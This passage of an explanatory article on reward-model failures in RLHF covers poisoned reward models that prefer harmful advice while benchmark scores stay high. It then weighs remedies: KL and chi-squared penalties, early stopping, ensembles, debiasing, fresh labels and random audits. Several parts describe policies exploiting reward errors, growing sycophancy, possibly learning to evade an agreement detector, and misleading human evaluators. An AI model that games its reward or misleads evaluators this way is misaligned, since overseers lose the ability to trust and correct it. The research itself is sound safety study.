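On the seven subjects outside its training, the version trained on medicine preferred harm 86% of the time, and the one trained on finance did so 97% of the time. Their RewardBench 2 scores wouldn't have revealed this, because they fell by only about 5 points, to 78.5 and 79.0, still above the unmodified Qwen-based version's 77.9.

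The control helps explain why so few labels had such a large effect. Politeness training alone shrank the average score gap in favour of sound advice from 37 points to 3, but it rarely reversed the order. Harmful labels shrank the gap in the same way and then reversed it. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that the shrinking is necessary for the reversal, and they didn't train a policy with the damaged reward models. The models' accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points but stayed at 85% or higher.

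### Testing the remedies

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. At any given divergence, quality was the same with or without it. The penalty is also small when a policy makes a rare trick common. In the email example, raising the share of emails that cite the invented law from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 adds only 0.37 nats. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.04 points, while the average score rises by about 0.5. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners that exploit learned rewards, cites a proof that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. The same change in the emails produces a chi-squared divergence of 9.8, compared with a KL divergence of 0.37.

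Early stopping works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked, which the reward doesn't show. Detecting the peak takes human comparisons during training, or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues devised for rubrics. The checks need to start early, since the legal model's accuracy had dropped by a third within the first 45 of its 476 steps. Stopping early only limits a bias such as sycophancy, because the bias can grow from the first update.

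An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If two reward models each overrate an invented law 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both overrate it only 1% of the time. If they learned the mistake from the same labels, the second model doesn't help catch it. Wang and colleagues used the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama reward model. Responses grew to 728 tokens, and the policy's win rate against the starting model was 61%, compared with 67% for ordinary training.

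Debiasing targets a known error directly, but it can overcorrect. In the same experiments, a length penalty cut responses to 152 tokens and lowered the win rate to 60%. NVIDIA's length adjustment for Nemotron shortened responses without reducing accuracy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that prevents any increase in sycophancy. In the rent example, the penalty is 0.2, which keeps agreement at 20%. They haven't trained a model with this penalty. It also requires a program that detects agreement, and the policy could learn to evade detection.

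Yoon and colleagues correct automatic checks by adding a bonus when a response is about as probable, given the request alone, as the starting model's own answers. They give no reward if it is more probable, because models trained only to raise this probability learned to repeat phrases. The judge's rating held at 4.6 out of 10, but the pass rate reached only 35% instead of 45%. Developers can use corrections like these only for errors that someone has already noticed.

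Fresh labels can expose new errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final quality. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is 0.69. This estimate assumes that every round behaves like the first, but Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the gains shrank from round to round.

Wang and colleagues also tried random audits. For a sample of responses, they replaced the reward with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the response by too much. Auditing 20% of responses with small penalties raised the win rate from 67% to 71%. Auditing 2% with penalties ten times as large made almost no difference.

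In those audits, the gold model was right by definition. People who label new responses can correct a reward model where it mispredicts their judgments, but they will repeat their own mistakes. Giving them more time may not be enough. Wen and colleagues' reward model for the question-answering task was trained on labels from people with no time limit, but training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%.
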